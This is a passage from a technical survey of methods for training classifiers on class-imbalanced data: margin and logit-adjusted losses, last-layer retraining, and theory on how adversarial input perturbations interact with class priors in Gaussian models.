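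Weights also keep their effect when the model cannot separate the training data. Xu and colleagues proved that weights then permanently shift a linear boundary. Overlap between the true classes is not enough to preserve this effect. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still made little difference. Weights have a strong effect again under adversarial training, which a later section covers.

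### Wider margins for rare classes

Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019 to choose the margins directly. They derived a bound on the error of class $j$ that grows with $1/(\gamma_j\sqrt{n_j})$, where $\gamma_j$ is the class's margin and $n_j$ its number of training examples. Moving the boundary between two classes widens one margin by as much as it narrows the other. Under this constraint, the average of the two bounds is lowest when each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the rare class's margin should be about 3.2 times as wide as the common class's.

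Their label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss subtracts this margin from the score of the correct class during training:

$$\ell_{\text{LDAM}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,z_j-(z_y-\Delta_y)}\Big), \qquad \Delta_y = C\,n_y^{-1/4},$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $C$ is a constant to tune. A fixed subtraction would fade for the same reason as a class weight if the scores could grow without limit. But Cao and colleagues also rescale the inputs and weight vectors of the last layer to length 1. They did this to make the margin easier to tune, and it also bounds the scores, so the margin continues to matter.

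They combined the loss with delayed reweighting, which trains the network without class weights until the last scheduled cut in the learning rate and then applies them. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, LDAM alone reduced balanced error from 29.64% to 26.65%, and LDAM with delayed weights reduced it to 22.97%. Most of the gain probably came from the schedule, since delayed weights with the same margin for every class reached 24.94%. On iNaturalist 2018, the combination reduced error from 42.86% to 32.00%.

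Applying strong weights from the start of training can greatly increase error. On a version of CIFAR-100 (100 classes) in which half the classes had a hundredth as many images as the other half, the class-balanced weights of Cui and colleagues raised the error from 61.45% to 78.69%. LDAM with delayed weights had an error of 54.64%. Cao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the features, which are the outputs of the second-to-last layer that the last layer uses to compute its scores. Before the learning rate fell, unweighted training produced better features than reweighting or resampling did. They said they could not fully explain why the delay works.

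### Retraining only the last layer

If unweighted training produces good features, a developer can keep them and correct only the last layer. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the imbalanced data as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with class-balanced sampling. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) gives the probability of drawing a particular example of class $y$ as $1/(K n_y)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_y$ is the number of training examples in class $y$. The retraining improved accuracy on tail classes.

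Balanced sampling is equivalent to reweighting on average, so by the argument above its effect should also fade if the frozen features separate the training classes and the retraining runs long enough. Kang and colleagues' second method avoids this, because it changes the last layer after training has ended. The weight vectors of head classes tend to be longer than those of tail classes, which gives head classes higher scores. The method, $\tau$-normalisation, replaces each class's weight vector $w_c$ with

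$$\hat w_c = \frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert^{\tau}}.$$

Setting $\tau=0$ leaves the weights unchanged, and $\tau=1$ gives every class a weight vector of the same length. Researchers still use both $\tau$-normalisation and classifier retraining. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) chose $\tau$-normalisation partly because it adds no computation to training. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) found that retraining the last layer still recovers tail accuracy after the whole network has trained with a loss that accounts for the class priors. This suggests that such a loss does not fully correct for class imbalance on its own.

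### Multiplying scores instead of shifting them

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, worked out which changes to the loss survive a perfect fit. Their vector-scaling (VS) loss has three settings for each class, a weight $\omega_c$, an additive shift $\iota_c$ and a multiplier $\Delta_c$ (unrelated to the LDAM margin):

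$$\ell_{\text{VS}} = -\,\omega_y\log\frac{e^{\Delta_y z_y+\iota_y}}{\sum_{c}e^{\Delta_c z_c+\iota_c}}.$$

Class weighting changes only $\omega$, and logit adjustment changes only $\iota$. For a two-class linear model on separable data, they proved that the multipliers affect the final boundary but class weighting and logit adjustment do not. In the toy example, a multiplier of 1/3 for the rare class changes its loss to $e^{-R(1-b)/3}$. As $R$ grows, the boundary approaches $b=0.25$, the solution of $(1-b)/3=b$, which makes the rare class's margin three times as wide as the common class's.

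At the start of training, a multiplier has the opposite effect. While all scores are near zero, multiplying the rare class's score by 1/3 affects the gradient just as a class weight of 1/3 would, so the rare class has less influence on training. Additive shifts can compensate for this. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, a network with multipliers alone had fitted about 93% of its training images after 200 epochs, and one that also had shifts had fitted about 97%. When both trained for 300 epochs, their balanced accuracies were almost the same.

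The VS loss had a balanced accuracy of 80.82% on this dataset, compared with 80.81% for logit adjustment, 79.55% for multipliers alone, 72.6% for class weights and 71.94% for ordinary cross-entropy. It also led logit adjustment by less than one percentage point in the other three settings. Kini and colleagues tuned these losses on the test images, and the VS loss includes logit adjustment as a special case, so the VS loss was unlikely to do worse. Their proof concerns the end point of training, and logit adjustment in the loss was still working well at 200 epochs.

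The choice among these losses affects how a network ranks cases as well as where it sets the threshold, so a developer cannot train with any one of them and rely on adjusting the threshold afterwards. In *Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability*, Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) trained networks with different VS settings on skin-lesion images with 200 benign lesions for every melanoma, then varied each network's threshold. The best additive strength ($\tau$) was 1 for catching half of the melanomas, 2 for catching 80% and 3 for catching 99%. Training a single network over a range of settings raised the best AUC from 0.884 to 0.911.

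### An analytical model from 2025

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, found a gap between the VS loss and its theory. The proof uses a two-class loss that multiplies the difference between the two scores. The general formula multiplies each score separately, and with two classes the model can cancel the multipliers by rescaling its scores, so training again ends at the maximum-margin boundary. With three or more classes, the multipliers can even prevent the model from fitting separable training data. Margin adjustment avoids both problems by dividing every score difference by a constant $\delta_y$ for the true class:

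$$\ell_{\text{MA}} = \log\sum_{c} e^{(z_c-z_y)/\delta_y}.$$

After a perfect fit, the margin required of each class is proportional to its $\delta_y$.

In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in a space with far more dimensions than there are training examples. Class $y$ has $N_y$ examples and a signal strength $s_y$, which measures how clearly its mean stands out from the noise. For two classes and no bias term, the error of the maximum-margin classifier on class $y$ against class $k$ approaches

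$$e_y = Q\!\left(\frac{s_y\sqrt{N_y}}{\sqrt{1+N_k/N_y}}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With signal strengths of 1 and ten examples of each class, the error is 1.3%. Adding 990 examples of the other class raises the error on the first class to about 38%, although it has lost no data. The classifier's weights are sums of training examples, and the random noise in 1,000 common examples drowns out the signal from ten rare ones. If the classifier also learns a bias term, the error on the rare class approaches 100%.

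Discarding the extra 990 examples would bring the error back to 1.3%, which agrees with Byrd and Lipton's advice. Margin adjustment with the best constants uses all the data and lowers the error to about 0.08%. In the model, discarding data never helps once margin adjustment is well tuned.

Shifting the scores after training also works, because no training follows to undo the shift, but the shift must be large enough relative to the scale of the scores. In the toy example, adding $\ln 99$ to the rare class's score moves the boundary by 0.46 at a steepness of 10 and by less than 0.005 at 1,000. For a classifier that learns a bias, Mor and Carmon derive a best shift proportional to the class size, whereas the shift commonly used is based on the logarithm of the class size. A well-tuned shift is at least as good as margin adjustment when all classes have equal signal strength, but margin adjustment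 can be better when the rare classes have the stronger signals.

These predictions held fairly well for kernel classifiers on CIFAR-10 features, with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, but less well when Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. With CLIP, multipliers performed about as well as margin adjustment but were more sensitive to tuning. The shift proportional to class size performed slightly better than the logarithmic one with ten classes, but worse in two tests with fewer classes.

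### Logit adjustment in current experiments

In a December 2025 paper, Cortes and colleagues extend logit adjustment and class weighting with two new losses. Both replace the penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, with $(1-p^q)/q$. The new penalty stays finite when the network is confidently wrong, and becomes cross-entropy as $q$ approaches zero. The generalised logit-adjusted loss (GLA) adds $\log\pi_c/(1-q)$ to the score of each class $c$. The generalised class-aware loss (GCA) weights each example by $1/\pi_y$ and divides the scores by a class constant $\rho_y$.

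*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar et al., September 2026) introduces BARGE and compares it with GCA and older losses. BARGE combines logit adjustment with a bounded penalty and a term that draws the features of each class together. The table gives balanced error in percent on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Loss | Kini and colleagues | Cortes and colleagues | Akhtar and colleagues |
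|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.1 | 27.2 | 32.5 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 27.4 | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| LDAM, no delayed weights | 26.7 | 26.6 | 28.9 |
| Logit adjustment | 19.2 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| VS | 19.2 | – | – |
| GLA | – | 20.7 | – |
| GCA | – | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| BARGE | – | – | 26.9 |

The columns are not directly comparable because Kini and colleagues used a balanced test set, while the other two teams thinned the test set like the training set. Thinning left only ten test images in the rarest class, so one mistake there adds a percentage point to balanced error. Within each column, though, logit adjustment lowers the error by 4 to 9 points compared with cross-entropy, and class weights change it by less than one point.

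Cortes and colleagues report that GCA has a slight edge over GLA under extreme imbalance, but the evidence is weak. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the error of cross-entropy fell from 61.5% at an imbalance ratio of 100 to 38.5% at a ratio of 1,000, probably because thinning a test set of 100 images per class by a factor of up to 1,000 leaves many rare classes with no test images. Akhtar and colleagues kept at least one image in every class, and their cross-entropy error rose with the ratio, from 64.9% to 74.2%.

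GCA's error on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100 also differed sharply between the two studies, at 54.0% in one and 95.0% in the other. The recommended constant $\rho_y$ is the cube root of the class size, so after a perfect fit GCA would give wider margins to common classes, whereas LDAM and margin adjustment give them to rare classes. It is unclear whether this explains the discrepancy, and GCA needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

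With correct labels, logit adjustment had the lowest error in seven of 12 combinations of dataset, imbalance type and imbalance ratio, and BARGE had the lowest in four. Class weighting did worse than plain cross-entropy in 11 of the 12. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 1,000, class weights raised the error from 74.2% to 90.9%. Fading alone cannot explain this, since it would leave class weighting and plain cross-entropy with about the same error. The result looks more like the damage from early reweighting that Cao and colleagues described.

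Wrong labels reduce the advantage of logit adjustment. Akhtar and colleagues replaced 20% or 40% of the training labels at random, on long-tailed data with a ratio of 100:

| Balanced error (%) | Correct labels | 20% replaced | 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 32.5 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10, logit adjustment | 28.7 | 45.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 64.9 | 76.4 | 84.3 |
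| CIFAR-100, logit adjustment | 61.9 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | 73.9 | 82.7 | 86.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit adjustment | 71.4 | 83.5 | 87.7 |

Logit adjustment kept its lead on CIFAR-10 but fell slightly behind cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Averaged over the six noisy settings, it was still the best of the older losses at 72.3%, compared with 73.6% for cross-entropy and 70.0% for BARGE.

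Random label replacement harms rare classes most, because most of the labels it changes come from common classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the rarest class had 49 images at first. After 20% of all labels had changed, about 310 images carried its label, but only about 40 of them belonged to the class. The measured imbalance ratio fell from 101 to 13, so logit adjustment corrected for a much milder imbalance than the true one. It also gave extra influence to a label that was wrong seven times out of eight.

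## Theory: how an attacker magnifies class imbalance

The theory so far has assumed that nobody alters the inputs. An attacker changes which threshold is best, and if the goal is to minimize prior-weighted error, the new threshold misclassifies more of the rare class. Dobriban and colleagues derived this result exactly for two normally distributed classes, a case simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose each input is a single number $x$, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class. The mean is $\mu>0$ in the positive class and $-\mu$ in the negative class. The positive class is the minority, with prior $\pi<1/2$. The classifier predicts "positive" when $x$ is above a threshold $c$. The attacker can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, where $\varepsilon<\mu$.

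### The best threshold with and without an attacker

Without an attacker, plain error is lowest where the two classes, weighted by their priors, have equal density. With $\phi$ for the standard normal density, this means

$$\pi\,\phi(c-\mu)=(1-\pi)\,\phi(c+\mu).$$

Taking logarithms gives $2\mu c=q$, where $q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$ is the log-odds of the majority class. The best threshold is therefore $q/(2\mu)$, which lies on the minority class's side of the midpoint.

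An attacker moves positive examples down by $\varepsilon$ and negative examples up by $\varepsilon$. The classifier then gets a positive example wrong if $x-\varepsilon\le c$ and a negative one wrong if $x+\varepsilon>c$. It would make exactly these errors without an attacker if the class means were $\mu-\varepsilon$ and $-(\mu-\varepsilon)$. Putting the new means into the old formula gives the best threshold for robust error:

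$$c_{\text{rob}}=\frac{q}{2(\mu-\varepsilon)}=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{2\mu}.$$

The attack therefore has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the log-odds of the priors by $1/(1-\varepsilon/\mu)$. If the attacker can cover half the distance from a class mean to the midpoint, the log-odds double, and a 4:1 majority moves the threshold as far as a 16:1 majority would without an attack. If the attacker can cover 80% of the distance, the factor is 5, and a 4:1 majority has the same effect as a 1,024:1 majority without an attack.

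The result also holds for inputs with many coordinates, as long as each class is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the attack budget is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. The best robust classifier depends only on the input's position along the line through the two class means, and is the sign of $x^\top\mu\,(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|)-q/2$.

Adversarial training with cross-entropy finds the same threshold in this model. Against a linear classifier, the inner maximisation moves every example by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side, so training is equivalent to ordinary logistic regression on two Gaussians with closer means. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns the true log-odds for those means, $2(\mu-\varepsilon)x-q$, which are zero at $c_{\text{rob}}$.

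### Why nonlinear classifiers do no better

A more complicated boundary than a single threshold, such as one drawn by a neural network, would not help here. The shorter of two arguments for this comes from Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, as Dobriban and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could ignore the classifier and always move positive examples by $\varepsilon$ towards the negative mean, and negative examples by $\varepsilon$ towards the positive mean. The budget permits this attack, so the strongest attack causes at least as many errors. Under this fixed attack, the problem becomes ordinary classification of two Gaussians centred at $\pm(\mu-\varepsilon)$, for which no classifier beats the threshold $c_{\text{rob}}$. Every classifier's robust error is therefore at least as high as that of the threshold classifier.

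Dobriban and colleagues' proof of their theorem is longer but establishes more. It relies on the fact that, among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by $\varepsilon$ in every direction.

Positive examples inside the region that a classifier labels "negative" are errors, and under attack so are positive examples within $\varepsilon$ of it. If a half-line containing the same share of positive examples replaces this region, the positive class's clean error stays the same and its robust error cannot increase. The same argument applies to the region labelled "positive", with the classes swapped.

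The two half-lines may overlap, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful test between two hypotheses, rules out a gap between them. Trimming any overlap can only remove errors, and it leaves a threshold classifier that does at least as well as the original on each class, with and without an attacker. Its weighted error is therefore no higher than the original's for any class weights, including those that give balanced error and plain error.

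### A worked example

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $\mu=1$, a positive prior of 0.2 and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The log-odds are $\ln 4=1.386$, so the best threshold is 0.69 for plain error and 1.39 for robust error. The table shows the error rate within each class for these two thresholds and, for comparison, for a threshold of 0, halfway between the means, and for the constant classifier.

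| Classifier | Minority, clean | Majority, clean | Minority, under attack | Majority, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 | 37.9% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 11.6% |
| Threshold 1.39 | 65.0% | 0.9% | 81.2% | 3.0% |
| Threshold 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Always "negative" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Averaging these rates by prior or by class gives the four measures of error:

| Classifier | Plain error | Robust error | Balanced error | Balanced robust error |
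|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| Threshold 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Threshold 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Always "negative" | 20.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier with the lowest possible robust error misclassifies 65% of the minority class without an attack and 81% under attack. Its robust error is 18.6%, only slightly lower than the constant classifier's 20.0%. Under attack, the classifier with the lowest plain error has a higher error than the constant classifier.

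The attack moves the threshold because it changes which examples a small shift in the threshold affects. Without an attacker, a shift affects examples at the threshold, and the two classes are equally common at 0.69. With an attacker, a shift from 0.69 affects minority examples at 0.69 + 0.5 and majority examples at 0.69 − 0.5, and the affected majority examples are twice as common. Raising the threshold slightly therefore correctly classifies two more majority examples for every additional minority example it misclassifies. This ratio falls as the threshold rises, reaching one to one at 1.39.

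The same explanation follows from a result that does not assume Gaussian classes. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible plain error by between half and all of the sum of two quantities: the classifier's excess plain error, and the probability that an input lies close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change its label. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 adds 2.5 percentage points of plain error but cuts the share of inputs within the attacker's reach from 15.5% to 9.4%. The boundary moves to where there are fewer inputs, which with these priors is further into the minority class.

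### Balanced error removes the conflict

Balanced error weights the two classes equally, so $\pi$ in the derivation becomes one half and $q$ becomes zero. The best threshold is 0 for any attack budget $\varepsilon$ below $\mu$. By the class-by-class argument above, no other classifier has a lower balanced error or a lower balanced robust error. In this model, the conflict between clean and robust error therefore comes entirely from weighting the classes by their priors.

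Dobriban and colleagues state the result for data with equal priors, where the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier are the same. The result also holds for imbalanced data if the error measure weights the classes equally.

Equal weighting lowers the threshold from 1.39 to 0, which raises robust error from 18.6% to 30.9%, well above the 20.0% from always answering "negative". As without an attacker, the choice between the two thresholds depends on whether a missed positive matters as much as four false alarms.

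In this model, reweighting, logit adjustment in the loss and threshold adjustment still give the same threshold under attack. The adversarially trained classifier has the score $2(\mu-\varepsilon)x-q$. Correcting for the log priors removes $q$ and puts the threshold at 0. An ordinarily trained classifier has the score $2\mu x-q$, and the same correction also puts its threshold at 0. Adjusting the threshold of an ordinary classifier therefore gives the lowest possible balanced robust error, which adversarial training can't reduce further.

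That conclusion fails for image networks such as those of Wu and colleagues, which had zero accuracy under PGD without adversarial training. Adversarial training can change only the threshold in the one-dimensional model, but in a network it also changes which features the classifier relies on. The model shows one effect of class priors under attack but omits the main benefit of adversarial training.

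### The trade-off curve

If a developer weights the classes by their priors, the theorem gives the best available tradeoffs between clean and robust error. For any classifier, there is a threshold classifier whose clean and robust errors are both no higher. Threshold classifiers therefore form the Pareto frontier, which is the lower-left edge of a chart that plots every possible classifier by its robust and clean error.

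In the example, this edge runs from a threshold of 0.69 to 1.39. Between them, plain error rises from 11.2% to 13.7% while robust error falls from 20.8% to 18.6%. Any threshold below 0.69 or above 1.39 is worse on both errors than the nearer end. The curve is steep at one end and shallow at the other, so a threshold in between can achieve most of the drop in robust error with only a small rise in plain error. A threshold of 1.0 has a plain error of 11.8% and a robust error of 19.2%, which is about three quarters of the possible drop in robust error for about a quarter of the rise in plain error.

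A developer can choose a point on the curve by minimising a weighted sum of clean and robust error. Dobriban and colleagues show that a threshold classifier is still optimal for this objective and that the best threshold is unique, although it generally has no explicit formula. With equal weights, the best threshold in the example is about 0.98.

For balanced error, the curve shrinks to a single point at threshold 0, with 15.9% clean error and 30.9% robust error. Both balanced errors rise steadily as the threshold moves away from 0 in either direction. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 lowers robust error by 2.2 percentage points but raises balanced robust error by 7.5 points.

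The priors also affect how much clean accuracy the best robust classifier loses. Without an attacker, imbalance makes a low plain error easier to reach, because guessing the majority class is right more often. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) proved that imbalance can instead raise the clean error of the best robust classifier. In the one-dimensional model, this error is lower at equal priors than at slightly unequal ones whenever $\varepsilon > \mu/2$.

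With $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$, for example, the best robust classifier has a clean error of 15.9% when the classes are equally common. The error rises to 22.9% when the minority's prior is 0.3, because the threshold has moved so far that the classifier misses three quarters of the minority. At a prior of 0.2 the error falls to 19.2%, but only because there are fewer minority examples to miss. The best ordinary classifier has a clean error of 13.9% at a prior of 0.3, so optimizing for robustness to the attack raises clean error by nine percentage points there, while at equal priors it doesn't raise it at all.

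### Adversarial training and the tail class

Adversarial training can make a tail class easier to attack because the best threshold for robust error favours the majority more. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) derived the tail class's error rates in a closely related model. Each input has $n$ independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ in the head class or $-\eta$ in the tail class. The head class is $r$ times as common as the tail class. The attacker can move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < \eta$.

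The best classifier for plain error and the best for robust error both give every coordinate the same weight. They compute the sum of the coordinates divided by $\sqrt n$, add a bias $b$, and answer "head" if the result is positive. This is the one-dimensional problem again, with means of $\pm\sqrt n\,\eta$ and an attacker who can move the scaled sum by $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. The two biases are

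$$b_{\text{nat}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta},\qquad b_{\text{rob}}=\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the errors on the tail class are:

| Classifier | Clean error on the tail | Robust error on the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Best for plain error | $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,\eta+b_{\text{nat}})$ | $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,(\eta-\varepsilon)+b_{\text{nat}})$ |
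| Best for robust error | $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,\eta+b_{\text{rob}})$ | $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,(\eta-\varepsilon)+b_{\text{rob}})$ |

All four errors increase with the imbalance ratio. When $r > 1$, $b_{\text{rob}}$ is larger than $b_{\text{nat}}$, and a larger bias produces more errors on the tail class. As a corollary, the classifier with the lowest overall robust error has a higher robust error on the tail class than the classifier trained without any attack.

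Cho and colleagues ran simulations with two coordinates, $\eta=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and ratios of 1, 2 and 5. For these settings, the formulas give the following robust errors on the tail:

| Imbalance ratio | Best for plain error | Best for robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 44.5% | 66.7% |

At a ratio of 5, the head class's robust error falls from 10.1% to 3.3%. This lowers overall robust error from 15.8% to 13.8%, even though two thirds of the tail class is now open to attack.

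The inequality becomes an equality when the classes count equally. Multiplying the tail class's error by a weight $w$ changes $\ln r$ to $\ln(r/w)$ in the derivation of both biases. Full class weighting sets $w=r$, which makes both biases zero. The two classifiers are then identical, and the tail's robust error is 24.0% at every ratio. A weight between 1 and $r$ reduces the gap without closing it. A weight above $r$ reverses the inequality, and adversarial training then protects the tail at the expense of the head.

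In a similar Gaussian model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the sign of the bias determines which class has higher clean and robust error. They also prove that adversarial training can bring the bias to zero without class weights if it uses a larger budget for the minority class than for the majority class.

In one dimension, this requires $\mu-\varepsilon_{\text{maj}} > \sqrt{2\ln r}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{maj}}$ is the training budget for the majority. With a 4:1 majority, this threshold is 1.67. If $\mu=3$ and the majority's budget is 0.5, a minority budget of about 1.14 is enough. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, $\mu$ is only 1, so no choice of budgets works, though class weights are not subject to this limit.

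### How far the tail result extends

Cho and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT, using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained network was more robust overall at every imbalance ratio they tried, but the ordinary network was more robust on the tail classes, as the corollary predicts. The small budget matters because ordinary networks fail in every class at the usual 8/255, so adversarial training can hardly do worse than ordinary training on the tail.

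The corollary also depends on all the coordinates being equally informative, so adversarial training can change only the bias. If instead one coordinate has a mean of 2 and a hundred others have a mean of 0.2, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an imbalance ratio of 5, the best ordinary classifier uses all 101 coordinates. The attacker can reverse the signs of the hundred smaller means, and the classifier's robust error on the tail is 91%.

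For this kind of attack, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best robust linear classifier shrinks each mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and ignores any coordinate whose mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Here it keeps only the strong coordinate. Its bias still favours the head class, but its robust error on the tail is 17%. Adversarial training thus shifts the boundary against a tail class, but it can also make the classifier rely on features that are harder to attack. Equal class weights remove the shift while keeping the reliance on those features.

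### Assumptions

These results describe the best possible classifiers when the distribution is known. A developer has to estimate the classes from data, and a tail class may have only a hundred examples. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the measured robust error of linear classifiers with $p$ coordinates approaches the true one at a rate of $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $n$ is now the number of examples. For the error within a tail class, the relevant $n$ is the number of examples in that class, so equal weighting puts half the objective on the less reliable of the two error estimates.

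The Gaussian results also require the two classes to have the same spread in every direction. The threshold formula extends to some distributions with uneven spread, such as those whose means differ only along the direction of least spread. In general, though, clean and robust error can still conflict when the priors are equal. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) derives a best robust direction that changes with the attacker's budget when the spread is uneven. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that under an $\ell_\infty$ attack on coordinates with independent noise, the conflict disappears at equal priors only if all the nonzero coordinates of the mean have the same size.

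The attacker in this model perturbs both classes, whereas fraudsters disguise only fraudulent payments. If the attacker in Dobriban and colleagues' example can perturb only the minority class, that class's effective mean falls to 0.5 while the majority's stays at −1, and the threshold that minimizes balanced robust error shifts from 0 to −0.25.

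## Theory: what balancing the classes does not fix

Weighting two classes equally removed the conflict between clean and robust error in the Gaussian model with an $\ell_2$ attack. In that model, both classes had the same spread, and the attack never changed which features a classifier should use. Image attacks usually have an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which changes the best features. Real problems also tend to have more than two classes, some harder than others. Equal class weights help less in these cases.

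### When the attack changes the best features

Suppose two classes are equally common and each input has 26 independent features with variance 1. One strong feature has a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The other 25 are weak, with means of 0.2 and −0.2. The attacker can move every feature by up to 0.3.

| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean error (all 26 features) | 7.9% | 44.4% |
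| Best for robust error (strong feature only) | 15.9% | 24.2% |

Without an attacker, the weak features are worth using because all 26 features together put each class mean $\sqrt{1+25\times0.04}=\sqrt2$ standard deviations from the boundary, compared with 1 for the strong feature alone. But the attack can reverse the weak means, so the best robust classifier ignores those features, as in the earlier example with a hundred weak coordinates. No classifier has a lower robust error, because the attacker could cancel the weak means exactly and leave only the strong feature, with a mean of 0.7.

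The classes are already equal here, so class weights and threshold adjustment have nothing to correct. A developer must either accept twice the clean error or leave the classifier open to attack.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, separate this cost from the cost of imbalance. They take two Gaussian classes with means $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The negative class is $R$ times as common as the positive one. The attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, and $q$ is the number for which $1/p+1/q=1$, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack has $q=1$. Write $d=\theta^+-\theta^-$. The best ordinary linear classifier has weights $u$ and the best robust one has weights $v$, where

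$$\Sigma u=d,\qquad \Sigma v=d-2\varepsilon\,\partial\lVert v\rVert_q .$$

The symbol $\partial$ stands for the gradient, or a subgradient where the norm has a corner. The lengths of the two weight vectors, measured with $\Sigma$, are $r=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$ and $s=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. The theorem gives the clean error of each classifier within each class:

$$e_{\text{ordinary}}=\Phi\Big(-\frac{u^\top d}{2r}\pm\frac{\ln R}{r}\Big),\qquad e_{\text{robust}}=\Phi\Big(-\frac{v^\top d}{2s}\pm\frac{\ln R}{s}\Big),$$

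with a plus sign for the minority class and a minus sign for the majority.

The first term in each formula depends only on the direction of the weights. Hu and colleagues prove that $v^\top d/2s$ equals $u^\top d/2r$ when the two directions are the same and is smaller otherwise. Changing the direction therefore raises the clean error of both classes, even when $R=1$.

The second term depends on the length of the weight vector. The robust weights are always shorter, so $\ln R$ has a larger effect, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's, as in the model with an $\ell_2$ attack. Hu and colleagues explain the shortening by showing that the equation for $v$ has the same form as the one for linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. A larger attack budget corresponds to a stronger penalty. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this is the lasso penalty, which sets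 small weights exactly to zero.

Making the negative class four times as common in the 26-feature example brings in both effects. The length falls from 2.83 to 1.40, and the clean errors are:

| Classifier | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weighted by priors | 17.8% | 2.8% |
| Robust, weighted by priors | 49.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary, equal class weights | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Robust, equal class weights | 15.9% | 15.9% |

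Equal class weights close the gap between the classes for both classifiers, but the robust classifier still has twice the clean error of the ordinary one.

The features determine how much of the damage balancing can repair. Hu and colleagues give an example with four features of mean 1, 48 of mean 0.5, an attack budget of 0.75 and a majority about 7.4 times as common as the minority. The minority's clean error is below 0.1% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for the robust one. Equal class weights would lower the 50% to 2.3%, so nearly all the damage in this case comes from the imbalance.

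### Heavy tails and experiments on images

Robustness does not always widen the gap between a rare class and a common one. Hu and colleagues also study Cauchy distributions, which have far more extreme values than Gaussians. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the two class means in any coordinate. If $R$ is at least $2+4D^2$, the best ordinary linear classifier and the best robust one both assign every input to the majority class. If $D is large enough compared with $R$ and the attack budget, robustness narrows the gap.

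A one-dimensional example shows why. With Gaussian classes, bringing the means closer together pushes the best threshold further into the minority class. With widely separated Cauchy classes at $\pm m$, the best threshold is roughly $m(\sqrt R-1)/(\sqrt R+1)$, so bringing the means together moves it back towards the middle. For $m=5$ and $R=4$, an attack with a budget of 1 moves the best threshold from 1.74 to 1.43. The minority's clean error then falls from 9.5% to 8.7%, while the majority's rises from 4.7% to 4.9%. Equal class weights put the threshold at 0 with or without the attack.

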